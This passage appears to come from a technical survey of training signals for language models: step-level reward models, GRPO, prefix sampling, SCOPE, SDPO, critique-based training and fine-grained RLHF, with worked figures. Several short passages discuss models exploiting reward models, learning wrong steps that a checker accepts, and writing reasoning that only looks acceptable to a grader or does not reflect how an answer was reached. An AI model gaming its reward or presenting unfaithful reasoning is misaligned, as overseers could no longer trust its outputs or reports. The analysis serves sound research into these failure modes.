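| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better in all four comparisons, but the outcome reward provided at least 60% of the gain each time. The extra detail in the step labels came from computation using the same answer key, not from human judgement of the steps.

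That time adds up. With 10,000 problems, ten solutions to each and eight steps per solution, there are 800,000 steps to continue from. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the work with a binary search for the first error. For a wrong solution of eight steps whose first error is in step 7, their method, OmegaPRM, works like this:

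1. Continue several times from the end of step 4. At least one continuation succeeds, so the first half is probably sound.
2. Continue from the end of step 6. One succeeds again, so the error is in step 7 or 8.
3. Continue from the end of step 7. None succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

This tests three points instead of eight. With k continuations per test, checking a solution of M steps takes about k × log₂ M continuations instead of k × M. OmegaPRM also saves the continuations and searches some of the failed ones for errors. It favours failures that branch off where the model usually succeeds, since those contain mistakes the model should have avoided.

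Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million step labels this way. With the resulting reward model, Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. The final system also used weighted voting over several solutions, so the step labels don't account for the whole increase.

In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of tests to two. Their reward model first scores every step, and the largest drop marks the likely first error. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25, the likely first error is step 3. The solver then generates continuations from the end of step 2 and from the end of step 3. If some continuations from step 2 succeed and all those from step 3 fail, the guess was right. Any other result is used to correct the labels around that point, and the reward model is trained on the correction.

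This took a third to a half as much computing as continuing from every step, and less than binary search. But Chen and colleagues tested it only on models with up to about two billion weights. They also compared SAPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that usually gives each attempt at a problem one reward and compares that reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. After three rounds, SAPO scored 5 to 8 points higher on GSM8K with two of the three models, while GRPO scored nearly 5 points higher with the third. On MATH problems, which neither method had trained on, GRPO led with all three models, though some of its leads were slight. SAPO led with all three on the main programming test.

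### A step that can still succeed may be wrong

Continuations measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A model that has written 12 + 5 = 18 might correct the error in the next line, and the wrong step then gets a good label. A correct step towards a difficult proof might get a bad label because the model can't finish the proof from there.

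Math-Shepherd found that its automatic labels worked better than OpenAI's human labels for choosing the best solution to MATH problems. The comparison favoured the automatic labels, because that dataset was four times larger and came from models like the ones being tested, while the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions.

ProcessBench, a later test, asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. Its score, F1, is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compare two reward models built on the same seven-billion-weight model. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, and the one trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5. Labels good enough for choosing between solutions may therefore be poor for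 finding the mistake in one.

People and models that read a solution from top to bottom make a different mistake, which is to place the first error too late. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that the first step that looks wrong may come after the step that caused the problem. For example, a solver might go from x² = 9 to x = 3 and overlook −3. A checker may accept that line and flag an error only several lines later, when a length comes out negative. Marking the later line as the first error would train the model to treat a sound calculation as wrong.

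Wang, Yang and colleagues' method therefore checks whether each step follows from the lines before it and whether the next line can follow from it. When the two checks disagree, the method splits the passage into smaller steps and compares possible sources of the error. Checking continuations has an advantage in this example because those starting from x = 3 would tend to fail even if the line itself looked harmless.

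### The return to final answers

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned mathematics mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. According to DeepSeek's report, the team had tried reward models that score each step but abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Automatic step labels were not reliable enough, and human labelling did not scale. The model being trained would also learn to exploit the reward model, which would then need retraining. The team still thought that such reward models could help rank finished solutions.

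Chen and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that rewarding outcomes leaves room for cheating. Both concerns are reasonable, since attempt B would pass a check against an answer key, and a solver can learn to produce wrong steps that a step checker accepts.

Training on final answers gives no guidance when every attempt at a problem fails. But checking answers against a key is easy and reliable enough that DeepSeek was able to train a strong solver without step labels.

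Fan and colleagues used verdicts to train the step checker itself. Their method, TIPS, gives a model a finished solution to assess. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. It gets a reward of 1 if that final judgement is correct and 0 if not, and the step labels are never checked during training.

In one example, a line of a solution gives zero raised to an enormous power as 1, based on the rule that any positive number to the power of zero is 1. The checking model detects that the rule has been applied backwards, marks the line wrong and rejects the answer. Because this careful checking led to the right judgement, training would make it more likely.

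The model learned from only 3,200 solutions with verdicts. The table compares it with other models on ProcessBench.

| Model | Labels used to train it as a checker | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd data | Continuations | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
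| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Verdicts only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The rows differ in base model and amount of data as well as labels, so the table can't show that verdicts are better than human step labels. Only the two Qwen3-4B-Thinking rows can be compared directly, and there training on verdicts raised the score by almost 25 points.

Writing out the reasoning was essential. When Fan and colleagues had a sister model give its labels without reasoning, training improved its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. Two older methods that derive step scores from verdicts, without written reasoning, scored below 46 even with 197,000 solutions. The feedback in TIPS is a single verdict, but the output is structured, so the verdict can shape the written reasoning as well as the labels.

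### When verdicts teach a model to find errors

Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why this works. In words, their bound is

information about the steps ≥ difficulty − verdict error − looseness

Every term is in bits. The left side is how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are right. Difficulty is how uncertain the verdict is before the model starts reasoning. Verdict error grows as the model's final judgements become less reliable. Looseness is how uncertain the verdict remains once we know whether each step is right.

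Suppose half the solutions are right and the model can't tell which at first, so the difficulty is 1 bit. If 10% of its final judgements are wrong, the verdict error is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right leaves little doubt about whether the solution is right, so looseness is close to zero and the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If looseness were 0.4 bits, the minimum would drop to 0.13 bits.

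Reasoning that contained only the sentence "there is a mistake somewhere" would carry information about the steps, and could satisfy the bound without locating any error. So the evidence that TIPS finds the position of errors comes from the experiments.

When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of those experiments, its final judgements quickly improved, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out why. A version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. A developer using this method therefore needs some solutions with marked steps for testing, even if they need none for training.

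The gains were also smaller for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many turns with tools such as web search. With TIPS, the average share of first errors located rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, but it fell for one model on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, and then no single step on the record is clearly wrong. In that case, a verdict on the whole task provides little information about the steps the agent did take.

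### Step-level reward models in 2026

Step-level reward models are still in use, and Fan and colleagues describe them as central to choosing between solutions and to credit assignment. But a general model can now do much of the step checking with only a prompt. In their tests, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model not specially trained to check steps, located errors better than every trained reward model.

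Large gains in finding errors can also bring only small gains in final answers. Fan and colleagues had each checker choose one of eight solutions to each problem, using problems from five maths collections. Majority voting got 67.8% right on average, and a perfect checker would have got 78.1%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 72.8% before training, and TIPS raised this only to 73.3%, although it raised the model's ProcessBench score by almost 25 points. Similarly, region labels on cancer slides improved the localised predictions far more than the verdict.

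Using step scores to steer a solution as the model writes it has also been disappointing. In tree search, a model proposes several next steps, keeps those with the best scores and continues from there. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that this was no more accurate than writing several complete solutions and picking the best, although it took considerably more computation. The step scores were poor estimates of whether a partial solution would succeed, and they became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper. Scoring errors also do more damage during a search, because the model may abandon a good line of reasoning it would otherwise have finished.

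### Whether the written steps are the real reasoning

All these methods mark what a model writes, but Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the written steps may not show how it reached its answer. Most of the computation takes place inside the network. If a problem is familiar, the network might determine the answer at once and then generate a plausible derivation. The steps would then play no part in producing the answer, like a tissue map drawn beside an end-to-end diagnosis.

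Written steps can influence the answer, because a language model reads its own earlier text as it writes. A developer can test this by changing a step, just as they would intervene on a concept. For example, they could change Maya's total from 17 to 18 and let the model continue. If the model now gives £2, the answer depends on that line. If it still gives £3 without mentioning the discrepancy, it must have got the answer some other way. The developer has to repeat the test on many problems, since a model may rely on its written steps for hard sums and ignore them for easy ones.

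Whether the written steps match the model's actual reasoning matters less for choosing between solutions than for retraining. A proof with no wrong steps is valid however the model came up with it, and a pupil can learn from it. In retraining, though, penalising a wrong line may change how the model reasons or only what it writes down.

In 2023, OpenAI argued that process supervision has a safety advantage because it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The same training could also produce reasoning that only looks acceptable, particularly if the grader is another model that can be fooled. Final-answer training doesn't reward steps for looking acceptable, but it also does nothing to keep them accurate or readable, as the line about two days in a day showed.

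A developer who wants to check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct therefore has a reason to show graders only the result during reinforcement learning. This removes the model's direct incentive to make its reasoning look good, but it also means graders can't give feedback on each step, such as correcting a solver that has learned to write 4 × 3 = 13.

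## Reinforcement learning on pass or fail, and on written feedback

Developers now train many models for maths and programming much as DeepSeek trained R1, where a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and the model receives no other feedback. The check often produces more information, such as which line of code crashed and on what input. Developers can discard this information or train on it along with the verdict.

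### Eight attempts and their average

A standard method for training on verdicts is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a program scores each one 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then calculates

advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

GRPO uses R − b from the basic reinforcement learning update, with the group's average score as the baseline b, so every token in an attempt gets the same weight. The original version also divides R − b by the spread of scores in the group, but many later versions skip this step.

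| Passes out of 8 | Average score | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

When all eight attempts fail, every GRPO advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt went wrong only in its last line. In a group with some passes, that same attempt would get a negative advantage, which makes all its steps less likely, including the correct ones. The model also learns nothing from a group of eight passes, even if some of them reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

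If the model passes a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one pass and one fail is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

With eight attempts, the share of usable groups is:

- 50% pass rate: 1 − 0.004 − 0.004 ≈ 99%
- 10% pass rate: 1 − 0.000 − 0.430 ≈ 57%
- 1% pass rate: 1 − 0.000 − 0.923 ≈ 8%

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model passes 99% of the time also gives a usable group only 8% of the time. Groups with no signal are common in practice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, trained a four-billion-weight model on maths problems and found that 51.3% of its groups had either no passes or eight, even though they had already removed the easiest problems.

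### Steering the pass rate towards 50%

Zhu and colleagues argue that verdicts are most informative when about half the attempts pass. Each verdict then carries a full bit of information, and the share of usable groups is highest. There are also more pairs of a pass and a fail to learn from. In a group of eight attempts, four passes give 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, while one pass gives only seven. The number of pairs changes little near the halfway point, since three passes still give 15.

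Their method, prefix sampling, changes the pass rate by changing where attempts start:

- **One or two passes.** The model makes new attempts that begin partway through a successful one, which gives them a head start.
- **Three to five passes.** The group needs no adjustment.
- **Six or seven passes.** The model makes new attempts that begin partway through a failed one, so it has to recover from any mistakes.
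- **No passes or eight.** The training program discards the group.

The training program adjusts the length of the borrowed part until about half the new attempts pass. It updates the model only on the continuation, not on the borrowed part.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 14-billion-weight model matched the best result of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133. A 32-billion-weight model did so in 173 hours instead of 268. The smaller model's best score also rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. Some of the time was saved by not generating the borrowed steps again, but both models also needed fewer training steps. The feedback was still pass or fail, so a developer can make considerably better use of verdicts without labeling the parts of each attempt.

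Making easy problems harder mattered a good deal. On the maths problems, the full method needed about half as many training steps as ordinary GRPO (a speed-up of 1.92 times). When Zhu and colleagues helped the mostly failing groups but left the mostly passing ones alone, the speed-up was only 1.13 times. These figures don't come from repeated training runs, so the exact speed-ups are uncertain. A 50% pass rate gives the strongest signal about the problems in the training set, but those aren't necessarily the best problems to train on.

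### Repairing a near miss

Prefix sampling can't use a group in which every attempt failed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, repair one of the failed attempts instead. Their method, SCOPE, combines verdicts with a step-level reward model:

1. The model makes eight attempts, and a program checks the final answers.
2. If at least two attempts fail, the reward model scores their steps. The correct part of an attempt ends just before the first step that scores below 0.5.
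3. The training program picks a failed attempt with a large correct part, and avoids attempts of unusual length.
4. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the correct part and the true answer, then writes the rest of the solution.
5. The repaired solution replaces the failed one, and the training program recalculates the advantages.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, SCOPE repairs one, so the group has one pass and seven fails. The repaired attempt contains correct steps that the model wrote itself, and training makes those steps more likely. If only one attempt fails, SCOPE does not repair it, because a group of eight passes would provide no training signal.

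Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems and averaged its accuracy over six maths tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 39.2% |
| Verdicts plus the reward model's step scores as rewards | 37.7% |
| Whole solutions from a stronger model | 43.4% |
| SCOPE, with a weaker model making the repairs | 44.6% |
| SCOPE, with DeepSeek-R1 making the repairs | 46.6% |

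SCOPE gained 7.4 points over verdicts alone, but that gain includes everything DeepSeek-R1 contributed. Training on whole solutions from a stronger model, without the near misses, accounted for 4.2 of those points. The remaining 3.2 points are a better estimate of how much the correct parts of the near misses contributed. That estimate is still imperfect, because the scores for whole solutions are identical to those in the paper for LUFFY, a separately published method that may differ from SCOPE in other ways.

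Using the step scores as rewards produced a slightly worse model than using verdicts alone, whereas step rewards had helped in all four Math-Shepherd comparisons. The reward model was more useful here for deciding where to cut a solution than for grading it.

Ren and colleagues also define a measure of how many failures are near misses. Near-miss@k is the share of failed attempts for which

N − K ≤ k

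where N is the number of steps in the attempt and K is the number before the first error. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong in step 9 has N − K = 2, so it counts towards Near-miss@2 but not Near-miss@1. A solution with one slip in step 2 and sound work afterwards has N − K = 9. It doesn't count for any small k, although it too may be mostly correct.

Throughout training, Near-miss@1, @2 and @3 were lower with SCOPE than with GRPO. Ren and colleagues conclude that SCOPE wastes less correct reasoning. But SCOPE's solutions were much longer, and an error halfway through a long solution has more steps after it than one halfway through a short solution. The measures could therefore fall even if the model were making the same kinds of mistake.

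### Learning from an error message

SCOPE needs a stronger model that has been given the answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the error message instead, and let the model act as its own teacher. They call the method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO):

1. The model writes a program, and the test returns feedback, such as a division by zero in line 73 and the input that caused it.
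2. The same model receives the problem again with the feedback added. It doesn't write a new program. It recalculates how likely each token of the original program is, given the feedback.
3. The training program compares the probabilities with and without the feedback.
4. An update moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it made with the feedback.

The advantage now belongs to a token instead of a whole attempt:

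advantage of a token = ln (probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

Suppose the model first gave a probability of 0.60 to a token that begins the faulty division and 0.10 to one that begins a check for zero. With the error message, these probabilities become 0.15 and 0.40. The division token gets a score of ln(0.15/0.60) ≈ −1.39, and the check token gets ln(0.40/0.10) ≈ +1.39. Tokens that the message doesn't affect get about zero. The calculation covers the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so the model can learn to add the check even though its original program didn't contain one. The calculation doesn't use a group average, so it also works when every attempt fails.

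Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO, which matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. The training and validation problems appear to be the same, with half of the tests held back during training. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but the scores show how well the model learned those problems, and it might do less well on new ones.

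To test whether the location of the mistake mattered, the team averaged the token advantages into one number for each attempt. This version still did better than GRPO, so the feedback helped even as a single score. Giving a separate advantage to the most likely token at each position improved results further, and covering the 100 most likely tokens worked best, so locating the mistake also helped.

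The team also varied what the model received when it acted as the teacher. These are its accuracies after up to 60 training steps.

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output, such as an error message | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Test output alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, which took 80 steps. The large gain came from combining test output with a successful attempt, and the training program needs a verdict to identify which attempts succeeded. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made results worse because the teacher then tended to stick to that attempt.

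A successful attempt can replace written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was right or wrong, SDPO used a correct answer from the group to find the mistakes in the incorrect ones. It averaged about 70%, compared with about 67% for GRPO, and was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons. The verdicts already contained information about where attempts went wrong, because a pass and a fail on the same problem can be compared token by token, which GRPO doesn't do.

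SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Equal success with a third of the attempts

Hübotter and colleagues then used SDPO to search for solutions to hard problems, one at a time. The model tries a problem, receives the test output, updates its weights and tries again until a program passes. GRPO can't help here because it has no signal to learn from until a program passes.

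One experiment compared SDPO with simply making more attempts, and with a long conversation that kept feedback from earlier attempts in the model's prompt. On the nine hardest problems, 64 ordinary attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a pass. This means each attempt passed less than 0.05% of the time, so at most about one group of eight in 260 would contain a pass and be usable.

SDPO reached a 22% chance of success on these nine problems with about a third as many attempts as either alternative, which is the basis for the paper's claim of equal discovery with three times fewer attempts. On a set of 19 hard problems, it reached a 67% chance of success with about 2.4 times fewer attempts. After 2,750 attempts at the hardest nine, SDPO had succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts and 35.6% for the conversation.

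Counting attempts leaves out the compute used to update the weights, and the team kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved. Still, on 78% of the problems, the model never succeeded when it was given only the feedback from one attempt and tried again. Small corrections added up over many updates. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which took it 321 attempts.

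### Learning from a written critique

A failed program produces an error message, but a person or another model has to explain what is wrong with a poor essay or a faulty argument. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from a model with 235 billion weights. The smaller model answers, receives a critique and answers again. The training is meant to improve its first answer, since users won't usually supply a critique.

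Ordinary GRPO can train on both answers, but the model may then learn only how to respond to critiques. Song and colleagues tested two other methods:

- **Self-distillation.** Training makes the model more likely to give its successful second answer when it receives only the original question.
- **Feedback modelling.** The model also learns to predict the critique of its own answer.

Self-distillation can also have GRPO's zero-signal problem. If the critiques are so good that all eight second answers pass, their average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of the *first* answers instead, so training continues until those are right too. If one first answer in eight was right, each correct second answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

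The table gives the accuracy of first answers, without a critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out who is lying.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
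| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles but modest on MATH500, perhaps because its problems differ more from the training problems. In some cases, a critique led the model to drop a habit that still earned some passes, such as declaring every problem impossible.

The critiques came from a far larger model, so they could pass on its knowledge as well as point out mistakes. To check whether the wording mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation did worse. A bare verdict in words is therefore no substitute for an explanation, but this result doesn't show how good a smaller critic's explanations would be.

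### Why rare passes make a weak signal

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the slow start on hard problems. An update contains a signal, the direction that would help on average, and noise, the random variation between attempts. For training on verdicts, they find that

signal-to-noise ratio grows at most in proportion to √(pass rate)

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each pass pushes a weight by the same amount g, each fail pushes it by 0, and the pass rate is p. The average push is pg, and its standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives √(p/(1 − p)), which is close to √p when passes are rare. If passes push the weight by different amounts, the added noise lowers this ratio.

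- 25% pass rate: √(0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.58
- 1% pass rate: √(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.10

At a 1% pass rate, the noise in a single attempt is about ten times the signal. Averaging n attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so the signal matches the noise after about 100 attempts, or 1/p, where p is the pass rate. A written critique avoids this limit because it can be informative even when the attempt fails.

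The result applies to an idealised model early in training, while the attempts still come from the untrained version. Song and colleagues also have to assume that the critiques cover what the model needs to learn, since thousands of critiques about layout would not improve its logic.

### When the written feedback is wrong

Hübotter and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback, but they did not test this. The way each method works gives some idea of the risk.

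SDPO trains the model to match what it would have predicted after reading the feedback, without checking whether following the feedback would have produced a pass. In the paper's example, someone asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n, as most readers would expect. The feedback then says not to include n, and the model lowers the probability of the code that includes it. If that feedback had been a mistake, training would have taught the model to write a worse function.

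Combining SDPO with GRPO should provide some protection, since the verdict still counts towards the update. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, the combination helped the smallest model, which read the feedback least reliably, but slightly reduced the accuracy of the eight-billion-weight model. A developer may therefore prefer SDPO alone when the error messages are trustworthy, and has more reason to add GRPO when the critiques are doubtful.

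In self-distillation from critiques, a program scores the second answer, which provides a check on bad critiques. If a quarter of the first answers pass and a bad critique leads to a wrong second answer, that answer's advantage is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so training makes it less likely. Feedback modelling lacks this check. The model learns to predict critiques whether or not they are correct, and only the accompanying reinforcement learning counteracts the effect of incorrect ones. The check in self-distillation is weaker for creative writing, where a language model gives the score and may miss the same flaws as the critic.

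If SCOPE's reward model overlooks a mistake, DeepSeek-R1 receives a faulty solution described as correct so far, in a prompt that also requires the final answer to match the answer key. It may then reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. In that case, training would reinforce the mistake, because the program checks only the final answer.

### Tasks the model never solves

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether methods that assign credit to individual steps help when every attempt fails. They used a puzzle with ten branches leading out from a centre, each ten points long. The model receives a list of connections and has to give the path from the centre to a named end point. Their 1.5-billion-weight model never gave a correct path.

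Plain reinforcement learning on verdicts failed, as expected. VinePPO, which restarts the work partway through, also failed. Because no restart succeeded, the success rate was zero before and after every step, and the difference gave no step any credit.

In a related method, a different model makes the restarts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models that solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, so at least half the steps received a non-zero score. The learner still never succeeded, and its answers often collapsed into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the learner. A method that rewards varied attempts, in the hope that one would pass, also failed.

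All these methods worked on a version with three branches of three points, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training steps there than the plain method, though each step took longer.

What did rescue the hard puzzle was adding easier ones to the training set, with no change to the plain method. The choice of easier puzzles mattered:

| Easier puzzles added | Result on the hard puzzle |
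|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Learned to solve it |
| Two branches of five points | Failed, often after trying only two branches |
| Five branches of two points | Failed, with no sign of backing out of a wrong branch |
| All three | Learned to solve it |

The model could pass the puzzles with two branches, or with branches of two points, by using a shortcut that didn't work on the hard puzzle. Puzzles with five branches of five points required a proper search and were still easy enough for the model to solve. Developers often can't tell in advance which problems will do both, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty.

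Their evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one small model. They deliberately left out training on worked solutions and did not try written feedback. SDPO's success on programming problems suggests that error messages can help before the model's first passing attempt, because they contain information the verdict doesn't. The failure of the capable helpers suggests that outside information isn't always enough.

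### What training on verdicts improves

When a model passes more often after training, it may have learned to solve new problems or to make better use of what it could already do. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, using physics and maths problems. All of them write long reasoning before they answer, and an answer that doesn't arrive within a set number of tokens counts as wrong. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

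- **Finishing:** answering before the tokens run out.
- **Reliability:** being right more often once finished.
- **Reach:** solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in reverse.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 50% of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, for an accuracy of 44%. If reach does not change, finishing more attempts accounts for (0.80 − 0.60) × 0.55 = 11 points of the 14-point gain, and higher reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 3 points.

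With tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, whether a model finished its answer within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score, for both gains and losses. Much of this change was not new ability. On problems where a trained model did better at the smaller limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%, but the original models reached 80% when given about 64,000 tokens.

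By contrast, for the 16 models whose original versions nearly always finished within the token limit used in training, reliability on physics rose by 3.2 points on average and finishing by only 0.2. Across all 20 models, the average gains were 2.6 points from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. Finishing is therefore the largest source of improvement only when the original model often runs out of tokens. A developer who compares two models at a tight limit may mostly be measuring how much they write.

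This could also affect the comparison between SDPO and GRPO. On the science and tool tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, so some of SDPO's lead might come from finishing its answers more often, depending on how tight the length limit was.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of Yang's four problem sets. He also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After he ran more attempts and read the solutions, only five still looked like new ability. The original model could solve most of the others when given more attempts. When a trained model was only more reliable, the decisive step almost always appeared somewhere in the original model's attempts too.

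If a model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge, more verdicts may therefore do little to supply it. Supplying the knowledge during training isn't certain to help either. In a small experiment with an eight-billion-weight model, Yang tried five ways of providing the physical setup of problems. None clearly improved on plain verdicts when the model faced new problems without that help.

The graph puzzle shows that verdicts can extend what a model solves. Verdicts alone took that model from no successes to regular ones once the training set included problems of the right difficulty. Yang's 20 models had also learned from other models' reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which may have left less for it to add.

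## Human ratings of whole answers and of marked passages

A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a medical explanation is clear or a summary is fair, so developers turned to people's judgements for open-ended writing. In preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a single score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

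The reward model's loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into the probability that a person would make that choice. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the probability is 73% and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss is about 1.31.

Suppose someone asks for the three most common gases in dry air, and a model answers: "Nitrogen is the most common gas. Oxygen is second. Carbon dioxide is third." The last sentence is false because argon is third. If people compare this answer with one that says only that air contains various gases, most will prefer this one, and its high score rewards the false sentence along with the true ones. If they compare it with one that names argon, it loses, and its low score also counts against the sentences about nitrogen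 and oxygen. The score doesn't show whether an answer lost because it was false, irrelevant or incomplete.

A reward model may still learn from many comparisons which statements people dislike, much as Uesato's reward model learned to recognise wrong steps from whether final answers were correct. But the language model receives only one number for the whole answer.

### Marking the errors

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared preferences between whole answers with marks on particular errors. The researchers had a language model answer questions using supplied passages. Paid workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a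 reward after each phrase or sentence, plus one for completeness at the end.

The same group of workers also compared whole answers for ordinary preference training. Marking passages in one answer and comparing four whole answers each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Comparing wasn't quicker, probably because workers had to find the errors before they could choose.

Human raters found fewer errors of every type in the answers of the model trained on marked passages. Its answers were more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Raters preferred its overall quality in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%. With 200 test questions, that is 61 to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

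The preference reward model also did poorly, matching people's choices on 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness reward model was right on 70.9% of its own pairs. Workers agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of where rewards are given. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to provoke abusive text, and an existing toxicity detector supplied all the rewards. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the text's toxicity.

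Suppose a text's toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after its first, second and third sentences. Each sentence's reward is the amount by which it lowers toxicity, so the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The single score is 1 minus the final toxicity, or 0.5. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both methods favour the same texts and differ only in where they place the reward. Training with the single score reduced the model's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training with sentence rewards reduced it to 0.081. The detector that supplied the rewards also scored the test, so either model might still produce abuse that the detector misses.

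### Rewriting the false passages

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct errors as well as find them. Their model described images and often mentioned things that weren't there. Annotators rewrote the false passages in about 1,400 answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. A typical answer had 64 words and two or three corrections. The team used each original and its corrected version as a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their version of DPO gave extra weight to the corrected words.

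On 146 test questions, the share of answers with a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, covers only false statements about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Half of the overall drop came from extra training on ordinary questions about images, which on its own brought the rate down to 65.1%. That extra training did not reduce false statements about objects, so the reduction in those came from the corrections.

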